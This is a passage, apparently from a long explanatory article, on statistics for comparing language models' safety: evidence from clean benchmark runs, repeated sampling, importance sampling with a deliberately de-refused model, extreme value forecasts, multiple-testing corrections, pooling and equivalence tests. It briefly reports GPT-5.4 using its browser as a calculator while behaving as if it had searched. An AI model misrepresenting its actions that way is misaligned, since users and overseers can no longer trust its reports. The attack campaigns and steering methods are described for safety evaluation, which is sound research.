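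To reach a chosen ratio $\tau$, the tester needs about $-\ln\tau/(p(1-r))$ clean cases. With $r=0.5$, Kaur's figures are:

| Harm rate if risky | Odds of risk halved | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing a risky model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, a tester who starts from even odds should require evidence that cuts the odds of the model being risky by a factor of 100.

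Turning the formula around gives a boundary. If $N$ is the largest number of independent cases anyone could afford, a clean result can't reach the ratio $\tau$ for harms rarer than

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N(1-r)}$$

If there are 100,000 cases and the odds only have to halve, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms rarer than this, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The paper doesn't claim that any particular harm falls below the boundary, because the rates of harms such as help with weapons are largely unmeasured.

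The boundary applies to a passive benchmark, whose prompts are fixed in advance. Skilled attackers can learn more per attempt. Suppose a campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would be as much evidence of safety as a clean result on about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would succeed against 90% of both kinds, its failure would provide no evidence. These percentages are illustrative, and a tester would have to estimate the success rate against risky models by attacking a model already known to be risky. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the attackers choose each prompt in light of the last response.

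### What eight test suites can detect

Kaur also calculates the statistical power of eight published test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Here are four of them, with the probability that a model that causes harm in 1 of 1,000 cases would pass every prompt:

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a halving from 1% | Chance of a clean result at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 78% |
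| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 12% |

None of the eight has the 3,679 prompts per model needed for 80% power in a one-sided test (one that looks only for an improvement). If the starting rate is 8% instead of 1%, four have enough prompts.

These figures differ only because the suites have different numbers of prompts, since Kaur assumes the same harm rates for all of them. The smallest set, the 250 XSTest prompts, consists of safe requests that test for excessive refusal, and the largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so neither measures harmful responses. The calculation also ignores the pairing of results when both models answer the same prompts. If the safer model failed only on prompts where the other failed too, about 1,230 shared prompts would be enough, although that estimate is rough because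 the models would differ on only about six of them.

A clean result on any of these suites is also weak evidence about ordinary use unless there is evidence that the prompts resemble it. Kaur found that prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 against each other on one measure of similarity in wording, but only 0.057 against 9,089 real user requests. Those requests came from general chat, so the benchmarks could still resemble what actual attackers write.

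### Why one model's rate is easier to bound

A tester can show with 95% confidence that one model's harm rate is below 1% by running 299 cases and finding no harm in any of them. Distinguishing a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% rate takes 3,679 cases per model. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the advantage of the first test, because a model with a true rate of 0.5% would get through all 299 cases without harm only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of showing that such a model is below 1%, the tester would need about 2,000 cases and would have to allow some failures.

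Even so, 2,000 responses from one model are only about a quarter of the 7,358 needed from two models to compare them. A comparison needs more because the second model's rate has its own sampling error, while the 1% limit is a fixed number. For rare harms, a tester may therefore be able to show that both models meet a limit but not which one is safer.

### Failures that appear after thousands of tries

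A model that refuses a request once may comply if someone asks again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing bank details. The requests used no tricks to get around refusals. Each model answered once by picking the most likely word at every step, and then 10,000 times with normal random variation. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

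| | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on the first measure. With repeated sampling, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but to more requests after 1,000 answers per request. Llama's average harm rate didn't necessarily overtake Qwen's, because a model can give harmful answers to more requests while giving fewer harmful answers in total.

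In the earlier example about attempts per prompt, one model always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the rest, while the other has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt. If each person asks once, the second model fails a fifth as often, whether a million people use it or a billion. But the first model is safer against someone who needs working instructions only once and can try the same prompt six or more times. The volume of use therefore changes which model is safer only when people repeat the same request and a single success causes most of the harm. A company that limits retries could reasonably choose a different model from one that doesn't.

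*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports something similar for four models and about 225 prompts. Models that scored similarly on three answers per prompt had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two when they gave 20 to 100 answers per prompt. This evidence is weaker because the two measures scored responses differently and the paper gives few figures for the changes in rank.

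### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Ten thousand answers to each of 313 requests is more than 3 million answers per model. To reduce the number, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. They do this in five steps:

1. Find the direction in the model's internal activations that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones, by subtracting the average activations for one group from those for the other.
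2. Partly remove that direction, which produces an unsafe version that refuses less.
3. Keep the unsafe version close to the original, by blending the two models' word probabilities or switching back to the original after the first few words.
4. Use a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to alter the model, how much to blend and when to switch.
5. Sample $k$ answers from the unsafe version, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original was to produce it.

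The estimate for one request is

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,H(x_i)$$

where $H(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge marks answer $x_i$ as harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in 10. Among 1,000 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful and each has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is $100\times0.001/1000$, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct.

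The method matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The check is weak for the rarest failures, because 10,000 direct samples contain only about one harmful answer if the rate is 1 in 10,000. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so a buyer can't use it on most commercial models.

An accurate estimate for one request may still be a poor guide to a deployment situation. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 ways, without trying to make the requests more effective. Qwen had an estimated 0.02% chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 45% chance for one of its rewordings.

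Importance sampling can also fail without warning. If the unsafe version rarely produces some harmful answers that the original gives, most samples will miss them and the estimate will usually be too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the unsafe version using a method that monitors this problem and needs no examples of the rare event. They tested it on two small models and on events whose probabilities they could check, such as the appearance of a particular word fragment. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average.

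In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They pause it partway through many answers, copy the partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm, and drop some of the others. Each copy gets a smaller weight to keep the total probability the same, so copying the wrong answers makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

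*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often commercial models produce a rare behaviour, using only prompts and responses. The method takes the prompts that produced the worst tenth of responses, searches similar prompts for worse responses, and repeats. If reaching the target behaviour takes three steps, its probability is about $0.1\times0.1\times0.1$. The paper measured excessively long output rather than harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded 20,000 tokens (word fragments) on about 0.03% of prompts and GPT-5.4 on 1.3%.

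The prompts were artificial strings of tokens, so these rates don't predict ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues stress that models are comparable only on the same distribution of prompts. Changing the distribution moved some estimates by a factor of up to 100 and could also change the gap between models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning fell into repetition 1.2 times as often as Qwen3.8-27B with one set of prompts and 7 times as often with another.

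### Extrapolating from a smaller test

A tester can also try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) do this with extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. For each test request they estimate $p_i$, the probability that it triggers the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score, $\psi_i=-\log(-\log p_i)$. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it. Extending the line predicts, for instance, the score that only one request in 100,000 would exceed.

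The method depends on several assumptions:

- Requests in real use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and users don't adapt their requests to the model.
- The riskiest requests follow the straight line, and the test is large enough to include some of them.
- The measured behaviour represents the harm. Most of the experiments on misuse used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer would have cost much more.

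Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Across four Claude models, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That may be accurate enough for a developer deciding whether one model needs more protection.

A comparison is more demanding. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the errors in the logarithms of the two estimates, then

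$$\log\frac{\hat h_A}{\hat h_B}=\log\frac{h_A}{h_B}+(e_A-e_B)$$

Comparing two models' forecasts cancels the errors they share but combines their independent errors. Suppose each forecast is within a factor of ten of the true rate 72% of the time, and the errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed on the logarithmic scale. The forecasts would rank the two models correctly 59% of the time if their true rates differed twofold, 78% if they differed tenfold, and 94% if they differed a hundredfold.

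Jones and colleagues' test of a comparison did worse than that. They forecast which of two models would write the more effective attack for a given cost, and were right in 63% of 223 settings. Always picking the model that won more often would have been right in 54%. Where the true probabilities differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The two models were attackers rather than the models under test, but the statistical problem is the same.

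Forecasts based on real conversations seem to rank models better than forecasts based on prompts chosen because they had caused failures before, at least for harms common enough to appear in a large sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had a new model write the next response, and compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Most of the rates were below 100 per 100,000 responses. Across nine kinds of prohibited content and three pairs of successive models, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases. They were right in 12 of the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 8 of the other 14, little better than chance. Forecasts based on the prompts that had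 caused failures were right in 7 of the same 13 cases.

Comparisons between models probably benefit when the simulation makes similar errors for both. Harassing content rose from 32 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5 to 70 with GPT-5.1. The simulated rates, 28 and 39, were both too low but still showed an increase. This advantage may be smaller for models from different developers, which Williams and colleagues didn't test against real use. When they replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with an older public collection, the only kind of data available to most outsiders, the share of correct predictions about which OpenAI model would do better fell to 64%.

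Large errors in one forecast can still reverse a comparison. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. A buyer relying on that prediction would have wrongly chosen GPT-5.4 over a rival whose true rate was 10. Simulations may give no forecast for much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

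## Many situations with little data in each

A company that compares two models in 20 languages may have only a few dozen test cases in each. Some of the measured differences will then be large by chance. If the two models are identical and each language gets an independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A buyer who looks for a language in which one model is more dangerous will probably find one, and may reject that model because of a danger that doesn't exist.

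### Two ways to limit false alarms

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction limits this rate to 5%, but it requires more test cases to detect the same difference. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with slightly more power. With $k$ comparisons, it checks the smallest p-value against $0.05/k$, the next against $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

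The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the differences that a tester reports. If $R$ is the number reported and $V$ is the number of those that are false, then

$$\mathrm{FDR}=E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

The usual way to keep this rate below a chosen level $q$ is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank $r$ at which the p-value is no higher than $qr/k$, and reports the $r$ smallest. Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented comparison in 20 situations, where the other 15 are all above 0.05:

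| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit ($q=0.05$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

Without a correction, the tester would report five differences. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four of them, while Bonferroni and Holm each keep one. Benjamini-Hochberg's advantage isn't always this large. In Arawjo's simulations with pass-or-fail results, average power was 21% with Bonferroni, 22% with Holm and 26% with Benjamini-Hochberg.

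The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, not to any single item on it. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports 166 tests, of which 77 remain significant after the procedure with $q=0.05$. About four of the 77 could be false, but the procedure doesn't identify which. The procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. Tests that share prompts tend to be positively related.

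The result also depends on which tests are corrected together. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrected its main tests but treated separate analyses of single benchmarks and tests of interactions alone as exploratory, and reported their p-values uncorrected. This division is reasonable if readers know about it. But a buyer comparing models by situation may care most about the exploratory results, and should have them retested before relying on them.

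### Searching when a missed danger is costly

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes controlling the false discovery rate as common in exploratory work because it is less conservative than the Bonferroni correction. Searching for dangerous situations is also exploratory. A false alarm leads to some extra testing or a feature being switched off for a week, while a missed difference may harm users for as long as the model is in service.

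If new test cases are cheap, a tester can be more lenient still in the first round and check whatever turns up. Suppose two models differ in 4 of 40 situations, and each test has 80% power before any correction. On average the tester would get:

| Method | Real differences found, out of 4 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Bonferroni | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| No correction, then a second test of each flagged situation | 2.6 | 0.05 |

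Situations that show a significant difference in the first test are tested again on the same number of new cases, and a difference counts only if it is significant again in the same direction. Since about five situations need a second test, the total number of cases rises by only an eighth. This method finds twice as many real differences as the Bonferroni correction, with no more false alarms.

Controlling the family-wise error rate is better for public claims, such as an announcement that a rival's model is more dangerous in Swahili, because one false claim of that kind does damage even if the other nineteen are right.

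### Partial pooling

Corrections for multiple testing change which differences a tester reports, but not their estimated sizes. With little data, the largest estimates are usually too large. Partial pooling addresses this by estimating each situation's result from both its own data and data from the other situations.

Suppose the true safety differences vary from situation to situation around a mean $\mu$, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. If situation $s$ has a measured difference $\hat d_s$ with standard error $\mathrm{se}_s$, the best estimate of its true difference is

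$$\tilde d_s=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\mathrm{se}_s^2}\,(\hat d_s-\mu)$$

The fraction is close to 1 when the situation has plenty of data, so the estimate stays close to the situation's own result. It is close to 0 when the standard error is much larger than $\tau$, and the estimate moves nearly all the way to the mean.

Suppose the measured difference in one situation is 4 points with a standard error of 2, and the true differences across situations vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Partial pooling then keeps $1/(1+4)=0.2$ of the measured difference, which shrinks the estimate from 4 points to 0.8. The 95% interval runs from about −1.0 to 2.6 with pooling, and from 0.1 to 7.9 without it, which just excludes zero.

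One interpretation of this result is that pooling removed noise. If the assumptions are right, only about one situation in 16,000 has a true difference of 4 points or more in either direction, but one in 14 will show a measured difference that large. Nearly all of those will be small true differences inflated by chance, so a buyer who acted on the raw figure would be overreacting.

Pooling may instead have hidden a real danger. Suppose the difference in this situation really is 4 points, perhaps because one developer left the language out of its safety training. The formula still removes four fifths of it. If the other 49 situations are alike, they make $\tau$ small, so the estimate for the one exception shrinks more than it would in a varied set. The tester would need 16 times as many cases to cut the standard error to 0.5 and bring the pooled estimate up to 3.2 points.

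A tester can't tell from the arithmetic which reading is right, because the two differ on whether this situation resembles the others. But the tester can allow for exceptions. Suppose 95% of situations have a standard deviation of 1, as before, and the other 5% have a standard deviation of 5. The measured 4 points then shrink to 1.0, much as before, but a measured 8 points shrink to 5.9 instead of 1.6. The tester should also report the raw estimates beside the pooled ones, and collect more data first in situations where the two differ widely and the harm would be serious.

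Pooling can also erase an apparent reversal. If A is safer by 3 points on average but seems less safe by 4 in one situation, the same formula gives $-3+0.2\times7=-1.6$, so A is estimated to be safer there too. This may well be right, because a single noisy result is weak evidence against a consistent pattern. But a buyer who sees only pooled estimates may not learn that A scored as less safe in that situation.

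### Multilevel models of AI tests

In practice, testers usually pool with a multilevel model, which analyses all the situations together and estimates $\tau$ from the data. For harm rates, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{h_{m,s}}{1-h_{m,s}}=\alpha+\beta_m+\gamma_s+\delta_{m,s},\qquad \delta_{m,s}\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

Here $\beta_m$ is the overall tendency of AI model $m$ to cause harm, $\gamma_s$ is how risky situation $s$ is for every model, and $\delta_{m,s}$ is the extra risk of that model in that situation. Partial pooling applies to the last term, the interaction. Without the interaction term, the estimated gap between two AI models is the same in every situation on the log-odds scale, so their ranking cannot reverse between situations, whatever the data.

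HiBayES is the UK AI Security Institute's framework for such models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it on tests of ability, not safety. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Averaging over all items would give about 78%, because most of them are reasoning items. HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two domains, at about 66%, which corresponds to an equal mix of coding and reasoning.

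Luettgau and colleagues also compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on the same four benchmarks, both overall and within each domain and benchmark. A third example covers 11,650 attempts by four AI models at 165 agent tasks. Its statistical model lets the effect of reasoning effort vary by AI model and by task difficulty, which is the kind of interaction a buyer needs to know about. More effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. HiBayES can therefore estimate effects specific to an AI model and a situation, provided the analyst includes them in the statistical model.

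Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and note that it needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons. Both advantages come from the pooling, so they depend on its assumptions. The first example assumes a spread between domains with a scale of only 0.1 in log-odds. For an average harm rate of 2%, a spread of 0.1 would place most situations between 1.6% and 2.4%. The thousands of items in the example easily outweighed this assumption, but 20 would not. A model that causes harm in 1% of cases has an 82% chance of no failures in 20, so a pooled estimate for that situation would come almost entirely from data on the other situations.

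Their rule for comparing two models is also flawed. Two models count as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose model A has a harm rate of 3%, with an interval from 2% to 4%, and model B has one failure in 20 cases, with an interval from roughly 0% to 25%. They would count as equivalent, although B could be several times as harmful as A. Calculating an interval for the difference between the models avoids this problem.

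*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all the similar questions someone could have asked. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. The study tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). The second kind of accuracy has a wider interval, because another set of questions would give a different result. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know. A multilevel statistical model gave narrower intervals for that wider population than simple averages did, but it relies on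 more assumptions.

The same analysis separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. According to NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, a group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench tasks. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. On judging whether an argument is valid, the pattern was reversed. Collecting repeated answers to each question would therefore improve precision more on the second task, while adding new questions would improve it more on the first. The summary doesn't estimate how the gap between two models changes across tasks or languages.

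*TRIAGE* (2024), an older benchmark that tests models on medical decisions in simulated mass-casualty events, shows how to include that effect. It tests each model on every question under nine combinations of prompt and syntax. Its regression has an interaction term for model and prompt type, and lets the difference between models vary from question to question, with partial pooling across questions.

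#### Pooling related prompts

Benchmarks also often contain groups of near-identical prompts, which nobody may have labelled. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model, first released in October 2025, that finds these groups automatically. It represents each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, groups prompts with similar lists, and assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate. Because the number of groups is uncertain, the method averages over many possible group counts, giving more weight to those that fit the results. The final score counts each group equally, however many prompts it has.

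They applied it to four sets of attacks on two small open models, with 25 answers per prompt, and found that the usual analysis overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. One set tries to make a model output control codes for a computer terminal. Its success rates were:

| How the prompts count | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt equally | 31% | 21% |
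| Groups based on meaning | 26% | 24% |
| Groups based on wording | 25% | 24% |
| Groups labelled by people | 20% | 23% |

Pythia looks much safer than Mamba when every prompt counts equally, only slightly safer when prompts are grouped automatically, and slightly less safe when they are grouped by human labels. Much of this change comes from how heavily each prompt is weighted. Mamba must have done worst on kinds of attack that had many near-copies in the benchmark. Counting groups equally is sensible if we assume that real attackers are as likely to use one kind of attack as another.

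The intervals for the grouped estimates are no more than 4 points wide for this attack. They cover only the kinds of attack in the benchmark, so they understate the uncertainty about new kinds. Llewellyn and colleagues also fit their statistical model to one AI model at a time, so it doesn't estimate how the gap between two AI models varies from group to group. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) has the same limit because it models repeated tests of a single system. With 5 trials per task, its estimates closely follow those from 80.

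### Situations found by searching the results

All of these methods assume that someone chose the situations before seeing the results. Looking for situations in the results is harder, because subgroups can differ by chance. ISIS-2, a medical trial published in 1988, gave aspirin or a placebo to about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, and aspirin cut vascular deaths by 23%. As a warning about subgroups, the investigators also divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared to increase deaths by 9% among people born under Gemini or Libra and to reduce them by 28% among everyone else.

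An interaction test between those two groups would give a p-value below 0.01. But the test is designed for groups chosen in advance, and twelve star signs give 66 possible pairs. The mistake is easy to see here because nobody believes that Geminis should avoid aspirin. A finding that model B is dangerous for long Turkish prompts about money could be just as false, but the error would be harder to notice because the finding sounds plausible.

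Software can search far more groups than a person can. With 20 yes-or-no properties of a prompt, such as whether it is long or mentions money, there are 40 groups based on one property and 760 based on two. The software calculates the error rate in each sufficiently large group and lists the worst. Even with only 100 independent groups and no real differences, chance alone typically puts the largest measured difference about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is 5.4 points if the standard error is 2 points.

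The largest differences in a search are therefore exaggerated, including the real ones, because a group is more likely to come top if luck has added to its true difference. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions about documents. They tested a procedure, JANUS, that works as follows:

1. List the properties to check before looking at the model's errors.
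2. Split the questions at random into a discovery set and a holdout set.
3. In the discovery set, calculate how much the error rate differs between questions with and without each property.
4. Shuffle the properties among the questions many times, to see how large a difference chance can produce, and keep only properties that clearly exceed it.
5. Report a property only if the holdout set shows a difference in the same direction of at least 10 points.

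On a public benchmark, a variant of this procedure picked out questions containing many names. The error rate on these questions was 36 points lower in the discovery set (p = 0.008), but the p-value rose to 0.28 after correction for 34 candidates, and the difference was 5 points in the holdout set. Real patterns also shrank in the holdout set. Repantis and colleagues built a test in which some questions needed three table lookups instead of one, and the extra lookups raised the error rate by 67 points in the discovery set and 48 in the holdout set.

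JANUS was no better than the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Benjamini-Hochberg with $q=0.10$, followed by the same holdout check, confirmed the same six patterns in the constructed test and none in two public benchmarks. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained, Benjamini-Hochberg falsely reported patterns about 1.5% of the time, compared with 3% to 9% for JANUS.

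Both results from the public benchmarks are weak evidence that no patterns exist. With 115 to 160 questions, JANUS confirmed a simulated difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time and needed a difference of at least 36 points to reach 80% power. These experiments examined one model's errors. To search for differences between two models, a tester could follow the same steps but replace the error on each case with the difference in harm between the models.

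#### AI agents as searchers

Developers now also use language models to propose the patterns. An agent questions the model under test, reads the answers and suggests when a behaviour occurs. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested each suggestion on new queries to see how many were correct. Across five tasks, such as finding when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, the false discovery rate was between about 40% and 95%, depending on the search method. The tasks don't concern harm, but safety researchers use similar agents to look for dangerous behaviour.

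The remedy that Madras and colleagues tested splits the budget in half. The agent uses one half to propose patterns, and the other half pays for new queries that test them. Each p-value becomes an e-value, which resembles the winnings from a one-dollar bet against "there is no pattern". If there is no pattern, the expected winnings are at most one dollar, so a large e-value is evidence that the pattern is real. For a false discovery rate of at most $\alpha$ among up to $K$ patterns, the tester reports the $k$ patterns with the largest e-values, where $k$ is the largest number that satisfies

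$$\frac{k\,E_{[k]}}{K}\ge\frac1\alpha$$

and $E_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value. With $K=20$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a single pattern would need an e-value of 200, but ten patterns would need only 20 each.

E-values suit this kind of search because the guarantee holds however the patterns overlap. A tester can also return to a suspicious situation for more evidence without invalidating the result, by multiplying the e-values from successive batches of new queries. The procedure brought the false discovery rate down to roughly the 10% target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries. DISCO, a newer method by Madras and colleagues, doesn't require the tester to fix the number of patterns in advance, and it found more true patterns than the other methods that offer the same guarantee.

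### Preregistration and fresh cases

The simplest protection against false patterns is preregistration. The tester writes down the situations, the scoring rule, the main comparisons and the correction for multiple tests before seeing any results, ideally where others can check the date. This prevents anyone from picking out subgroups such as Gemini and Libra afterwards. But a preregistered list contains only the dangers that someone thought of. JANUS has the same limit because it checks only the properties it is given.

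A sensible plan is to preregister the main comparisons, search everything else freely, and treat what the search finds as candidates for a new test. Splitting the existing cases provides that test without writing new ones, but leaves less data for both the search and the test. Writing new cases avoids that problem, and a tester can often write 500 more Turkish prompts about money within days, whereas a second medical trial can take years.

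The new cases have to use new prompts. If a situation looked dangerous only because of a few odd prompts, reusing them would make it look dangerous again. The tester should also measure the size of the difference from the new cases alone, because adding the original ones would bring back some of the exaggeration. Once a tester has used a holdout set to revise the list of situations, that set no longer counts as fresh for the revised list.

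### A test for clusters that the data have chosen

Sometimes there are too many narrow situations to test one by one, and no obvious way to combine them. A tester with results in 80 languages could let an algorithm group the languages by how two models, A and B, compare in each. Testing those groups as if someone had chosen them beforehand gives badly misleading results, because the algorithm puts languages where A did well by luck in one group and languages where B did well by luck in another.

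In *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2026, first released in 2025), Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues simulated 80 series in which two forecasting methods were equally accurate, grouped the series by the methods' measured relative accuracy, and then tested the groups. The ordinary test wrongly found a difference in 82% to 100% of the simulations, and the error rate rose with more data. Like the conditional tests by Giacomini and White, their method compares economic forecasts, so it would also need adapting for harm rates.

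Their alternative calculates the p-value only over data sets that would have led to the same groups. The p-value then measures how often chance would produce a gap this large between two groups, given that the algorithm chose them. This lowered the false alarm rate to between 4% and 6%. Using the first fifth of the data for grouping and most of the rest for testing kept the rate between 4% and 7%.

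Splitting was also better at finding real differences. In one set of simulations, each of the two methods being compared was better for some series, but they were equal on average, like A and B in chats and tool work. With 200 observations per series and moderate differences, the split test detected the differences 89% of the time, compared with 18% for the main version of the new test. With larger differences, modifying the new test raised its detection rate from 48% to 92%. But when relative accuracy changed midway through the data, splitting gave a false alarm in up to 95% of simulations, because it tested only the later period. A tester who draws cases at random for two fixed models doesn't have that problem and should probably split the data. The new method would be more useful for logs that span several model updates.

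Akgün and colleagues also tested 13 forecasting methods against a standard one on exchange rates for 86 currencies. The ordinary test found differences between groups of currencies for all 13. With the corrected tests, most of these differences either disappeared or turned out to be differences in overall accuracy. One exception was the forecast that a rate won't change. It was much less accurate than the standard method on average, but slightly more accurate for a group of 68 currencies, including the euro and the yen. Its poor average came from large errors on the other 18, many of which lose value steadily.

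## Showing that two models are equally safe

Suppose models A and B each answer 300 test cases and cause harm in six. Both measured harm rates are 2%, and a significance test gives a p-value of 1. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to +2.2 percentage points, so one model's true rate could be 3% and the other's 1%.

If a non-significant result counts as a tie, a company that wants to announce a tie is more likely to get one by collecting less data. An equivalence test instead starts from the assumption that the models differ by more than an acceptable margin, and the tester has to collect enough data to rule that out.

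### Equivalence and non-inferiority

No sample can prove that two harm rates are exactly equal. The tester therefore needs an equivalence margin $\delta$, the largest safety difference that everyone agrees in advance is too small to matter. Let $d$ be A's true harm rate minus B's. The models are equivalent if $-\delta<d<\delta$. A is non-inferior to B if $d<\delta$, which includes cases where A is much safer. A company replacing B with a cheaper model A needs to show only non-inferiority. Equivalence matters when either model might replace the other.

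The usual method for showing equivalence is the two one-sided tests procedure. Suppose the margin is 1 point and each model answers 3,360 cases, with 70 harmful responses from A and 62 from B. The measured difference is 0.24 points, with a standard error of 0.34. The tester then takes three steps:

1. Test the claim that A is safer than B by at least 1 point. The measured difference is 3.7 standard errors above −1, so p is about 0.0001.
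2. Test the claim that A is more harmful than B by at least 1 point. The measured difference is 2.3 standard errors below +1, so p is about 0.01.
3. Conclude that the models are equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05, as they are here.

A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer. The models are equivalent if the whole interval lies between −1 and +1, and here it runs from −0.32 to +0.80. It is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at one end of the interval. To show that A is non-inferior, the tester needs only the test in step 2.

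Two models can be significantly different and equivalent at the same time. Suppose models A and B are each tested on 20,000 cases, with measured harm rates of 2.2% for A and 1.8% for B. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.17 to 0.63 percentage points. The whole interval is above zero and below the margin, so A is almost certainly more harmful than B, but by less than the margin.

### The number of cases

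If two models are truly equal, the measured difference has to fall at least 1.645 standard errors inside both limits. For 80% power, it may miss at each end 10% of the time, which requires another 1.28 standard errors. The margin must therefore be 2.93 standard errors, and the number of cases for each model is

$$n=\frac{8.56\,V}{\delta^2}$$

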